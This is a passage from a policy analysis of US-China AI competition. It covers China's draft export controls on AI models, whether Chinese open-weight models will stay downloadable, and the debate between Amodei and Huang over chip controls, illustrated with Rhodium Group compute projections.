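The meetings took place around the time of the American order, but China had begun to guard its AI before then. In April it told the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Developers of basic tools would only have to notify the authorities, while the most sensitive frontier models either could not be published or could be used only in China.

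Two of Reuters's sources said officials were deeply worried about Mythos because it might exploit software flaws and the United States might use it against China. Those worries would have existed even if Anthropic had never withdrawn the model. The order may have strengthened the case for restrictions, but Mythos's capabilities seem to have mattered more.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies to ban or restrict from export, 23 of them in AI. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for defence or essential infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the restrictions could apply to any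 model with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above this size, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it.

The proposal has large exemptions. It does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Officials said that they update the list routinely and that the changes do not target any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

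The Chinese approach is almost the reverse of the American one. The United States cut off a hosted model in June and had exempted open-weight models from its Diffusion Rule in 2025. China would leave hosted models unrestricted and require licences for some transfers of the models themselves. This would keep foreign customers on hosted access, which is the easiest kind to take away later. It would also let Chinese companies keep selling abroad, which the American order did not allow Anthropic to do.

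Chinese laboratories that serve foreign customers from data centres abroad could be affected by both Chinese and American licensing rules. The Chinese proposal covers restricted models deployed overseas, although it offers simpler licensing to companies that run their own computing centres there. The data centre's owner may also need an American licence for its chips under the November rule.

### Will the best Chinese models stay free to download?

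In July, researchers were already predicting a change. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings that China might soon regulate open-weight models because they were getting so close to the frontier. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), published two weeks before the draft appeared, argued that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

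Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought the Chinese government had not decided whether to do so. President Xi Jinping had called for "open source and openness" in a July speech, which many people took as a promise, but he also asked for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster pointed out that the government could have stopped DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot from publishing their 2026 models, so officials must have considered the risks acceptable.

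Webster doubts that the Communist Party will restrict open models for fear that dissidents will use them, as some people expect, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. An attack on Chinese computer systems with an open Chinese model seems more likely to trigger restrictions. The October draft supports Webster on this point, since the ministry gave AI-written malicious software as one of its reasons.

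A licence requirement would not necessarily end publication. If officials approved applications quickly, Moonshot could publish its next large model much as it published Kimi K3. But the government would decide on each release and could tighten its policy without changing the law, as the United States has done with chip licences. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) suggests that part of the purpose was to demonstrate this power.

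### Insurance that may run out

Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would keep the ones they already have if they were cut off, because no government can recall the copies. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) quotes a Chinese official as saying that Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads by July 2026. That figure probably includes many small models and repeat downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many organisations depend on them.

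However, the copies would slowly become outdated. If Kimi K3 was six months behind the frontier when it came out in July 2026, a country still using it in July 2027 would be about 18 months behind, even if progress did not speed up. Open models from Europe or the United States could narrow the gap, but nearly all the best open models now come from China. The country would have to choose between an old model it controls and a newer one that a foreign government can switch off.

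The United States could also restrict the use of Chinese models. In July a group representing 179 start-up founders and companies asked the government to keep these models available to American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. By August officials and lobbyists there were debating a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* opposed a ban and favoured safety tests for all models instead. If a ban extended to American cloud services, allied countries that use those services to run Chinese models as a backup to American ones could lose that backup too.

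Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of any models they may need and the computers to run them. This costs much less than training a model, and it works whichever government imposes the restriction. But it only preserves access to models a country has already downloaded.

### Do American restrictions make Chinese AI more open?

Jin and colleagues suggest that American controls encouraged Chinese developers to publish their models. According to Webster, this could happen because a laboratory without enough chips to both serve customers and train its next model can publish the weights and let users find their own chips, while still attracting investors and engineers.

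A shortage of chips gives Chinese laboratories a reason to publish their models, but they can do so only while the government allows it. As the models become better at hacking, officials have more reason to keep them in the country, whether or not the United States imposes restrictions. American chip controls may therefore have made Chinese AI more open for only a few years.

Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 could be an early test of the new rules, because at about 3 trillion parameters it would be well above the proposed limit. If Zhipu gets permission to publish it, the rules may change little in practice. If the government refuses, Zhipu will have to serve all its foreign users itself and will need many more chips to do so.

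## Is a delay now worth more self-reliance later?

The chip controls may slow Chinese AI for some years and leave China less dependent on American suppliers afterwards. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, writes that American policy has "undoubtedly bought time" but has also led China to build its own separate industry. Whether this is a good trade depends on when AI matters most. A lead in 2028 may be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s if the next few years settle which country has the most powerful AI, but it may not be if AI improves gradually for decades.

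Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known supporter of tighter controls, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known opponent. Both have money at stake. Nvidia wants Chinese customers. Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, as a Tsinghua University researcher pointed out in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

### Amodei's case for slowing China

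Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Amodei attributes this mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, a laboratory a few months ahead could extend its lead with every new model.

Amodei wants the industry to slow down so that safety research can keep up, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But Amodei also argues, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) examines in *The Race to What?*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slowed down more, China could take the lead and dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore asks the US government to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment,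 and to act against smuggling and rented compute.

The size of the lead matters because a mandatory wait would use some of it up. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. On this rough calculation, the longer delay could use up most of a six-month lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that stricter controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave room for a longer wait.

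Anthropic concentrates on chips because a government has much more control over them than over who has talent or ideas. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

### Would a longer lead be useful?

Amodei's argument depends on a lead lasting long enough to be useful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that leads disappear within months. Bauschard asks what the United States would be leading in, since one country could have the best model, which does not produce drones by itself, while the other has more factories and robots using AI.

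But even a few months can matter in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that, with help from its Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Chinese hackers could have looked for those bugs before anyone fixed them. This is a good argument for having some lead, but a weaker argument that the lead must be two years.

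The government must also be able to enforce the controls. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). If each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The gap does not prove smuggling, since many servers contain no restricted chips. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that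 servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, a price they think only AI servers could explain.

Enforcement may now be improving. After the November rule on rented compute, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks paused loans for related data centres.

Lifland agrees that powerful AI may be close but doubts that controls could provide enough time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States is likely to have. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. Only if the talks failed would it favor resuming research and trying to slow China by other means, including chip controls.

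Controls could also make such an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei was asking for cooperation while trying to hold China back. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if China expected American companies to build human-level AI soon, it might attack Taiwan or American interests before the companies' advantage became permanent.

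Anthropic expects the opposite, because it thinks a large American lead would give China more reason to negotiate. In September 2026, while the chip controls were in force, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is a small commitment for both sides, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether China would agree to slow its research while American controls remained in place.

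### Huang's case for selling

Rhodium Group reports that Huang sees AI that helps build AI as another step in normal technical progress. If he is right, no single year is likely to be decisive, and the United States should care more about whose chips the world uses over the long run. Huang argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

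David Sacks made a similar argument in July 2025, when the administration agreed to allow sales of the H20. He said the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market.

Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, during the scandal over Megaspeed's Chinese customers, but later returned. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia has a financial interest in the sales, which is a reason to check Huang's reasoning carefully but does not make it wrong.

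Huang and Sacks's argument depends on the claim that selling more American chips makes China less self-reliant. The Chinese government has made this doubtful by limiting imports itself. Sacks acknowledged the problem in December 2025, saying that China was rejecting Nvidia's H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of getting more American chips would be "huge, really huge", but dismissed the idea that they would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

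Selling American chips to China could even help Huawei abroad. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies use American chips at home, which frees older Chinese chips for export to poorer countries. Huawei currently has more orders than it can fill, so the scenario seems plausible if American sales grow large enough.

The two men could reply that the refusals came only after years of restrictions, which Tech Policy Press argues helped convince Chinese officials and companies that they had to become self-sufficient. If so, an opportunity to keep China dependent may have existed in 2022 and mostly disappeared since.

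Huang's argument also assumes that the United States could use China's dependence to influence China. This is much easier with rented compute than with chips already sold, because a cloud company can end a customer's access immediately. But each use of this power would give China another reason to build its own chips. The power might be most useful if the US government saved it for a single emergency.

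Strict controls also hurt American research. An article in Lawfare proposes keeping them but adding an industrial policy to make up for the lost sales. Nvidia hardly needs such help during the AI boom, but it might afterwards.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how the compute installed in the United States would compare with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, under each of the two policies. In the looser scenario, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In the stricter scenario, the administration enforces the limits on smuggling and rentals and withdraws the licences for the H200 chip.

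The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rules | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The ratio for 2027 without either policy change is 6. It is slightly higher under the looser rules, probably because Rhodium Group assumes the government would stop smuggling and unregulated rentals in that scenario too.

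For every 100 units of American compute in 2030, China would have 20 under the looser rules and about 6 under strict enforcement if its chip production grew slowly. If production grew quickly, it would have 33 under the looser rules and about 20 under strict enforcement. Strict enforcement therefore reduces China's compute by about 70% in the slow case and 40% in the fast one, if American compute is the same under both policies.

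In its summary of these results, Rhodium Group treats Chinese chip production as a separate uncertainty and tests slow and fast growth under each policy. Huang argues that the policy itself affects how fast production grows. If Huang is right, and production grows quickly under strict enforcement but slowly under the looser rules, the American advantage in 2030 is 5 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then give the United States only a larger lead in the earlier years.

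Even on that assumption, China would have no more compute in 2030 under strict enforcement than under the looser rules, on these figures. Opponents of controls therefore have to base their case on what happens after 2030, or on effects other than total compute.

The choice of rules also affects where China's compute comes from. Under the looser rules with slow growth, about 14 of China's 20 units would depend on American chips, and the United States could later withdraw the rented part. Under strict enforcement with fast growth, China would have made most of its 20 units itself, and the United States would have far less power to take them away.

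Controls on chipmaking equipment complicate Huang's argument. If the United States and its allies could enforce these controls too, Chinese chip production might grow slowly despite the extra effort, and the ratio in 2030 would be 17. Rhodium Group finds that China's domestic chip production becomes the most important factor under strict enforcement, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the Netherlands and Japan cooperate.

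### How much time would China lose?

The next table fills in the years between 2027 and 2030, and adds the year after, on the assumption that each ratio changes at a steady rate. It covers the case in which strict enforcement causes the faster growth in Chinese production.

| Year | US advantage, looser rules | US advantage, strict enforcement | China's compute under strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
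| 2027 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 42% less |
| 2028 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 30% less |
| 2029 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 16% less |
| 2030 | 5.0 | 5.0 | The same |
| 2031 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 20% more |

The effect on research would be smaller than the effect on compute. With the illustrative formula used earlier, in which compute has an exponent of 0.4, Chinese research output would be about 19% lower in 2027, 13% lower in 2028 and 7% lower in 2029. These losses add up to almost five months of research.

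China would then start to make up the lost time. Its research output in 2031 would be about 7% higher than under the looser rules, and if the trends continued, it would finish catching up on the lost time during 2033. On these assumptions, strict enforcement helps the United States if the decisive period comes before about 2033 and harms it if that period comes later.

The date is only illustrative. A higher exponent on compute would increase both the loss and the later gain. If the controls also led China to hire more AI researchers, it would lose less time and recover sooner. But Chinese chip production might grow more slowly after 2030, especially without better equipment, so recovery could take longer. The calculation assumes that the controls cause all the difference between slow and fast growth. China's chip programme began years before the controls, so this probably exaggerates their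 effect on production.

### When will the decisive years be?

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief by the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), describes the dispute over the controls as one about "timelines and predictions". Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming the economy by 2028. If that is right, strict enforcement would have its largest effects when they were most valuable, and most of the benefit to Chinese chipmakers would come too late.

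However, Amodei supported controls before the recent acceleration. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he was already worried about a race between two equally matched countries. Someone who shares this worry could support the controls without expecting any particular year to be decisive, but would then have to give more weight to what happens after 2030.

When powerful AI arrives matters less than what happens once AI can do most AI research. Rhodium Group asks whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether the effects would "play out gradually over time". If the leader pulled far ahead, it might not matter that China had more chips a few years later. If progress stayed gradual, or if China could copy each advance within months, an early lead would soon lose its value, even if powerful AI arrived in 2028.

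AI could also help China learn to make chips faster. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up semiconductor research. American companies would have the better models, but Huawei and SMIC have more to gain from catching up on methods that others have mastered. If advanced AI arrives soon, the benefit of the controls could therefore come earlier, but so could the point at which China no longer needs American chips.

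In Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, some Chinese analysts said tighter rules could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power, while demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips. The article also cites a CNBC report that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. Cheap services can run on weaker chips, so China may become self-reliant in running models years before it does in training them.

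A government that is unsure about timelines might prefer measures it can reverse. It cannot recall chips it has let companies sell, and it cannot easily persuade China to abandon factories that export controls encouraged it to build. Letting Chinese laboratories rent compute from American cloud companies is easier to stop, so it may be the best compromise if those companies can check who their customers are. But it would still help the laboratories train better models in the meantime, and they would keep what they learned.

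The United States may not follow either policy consistently. According to CEPA, the White House believes it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still thinks it can deny China the technology. The November rule was closer to Congress's view. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between its two scenarios, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.
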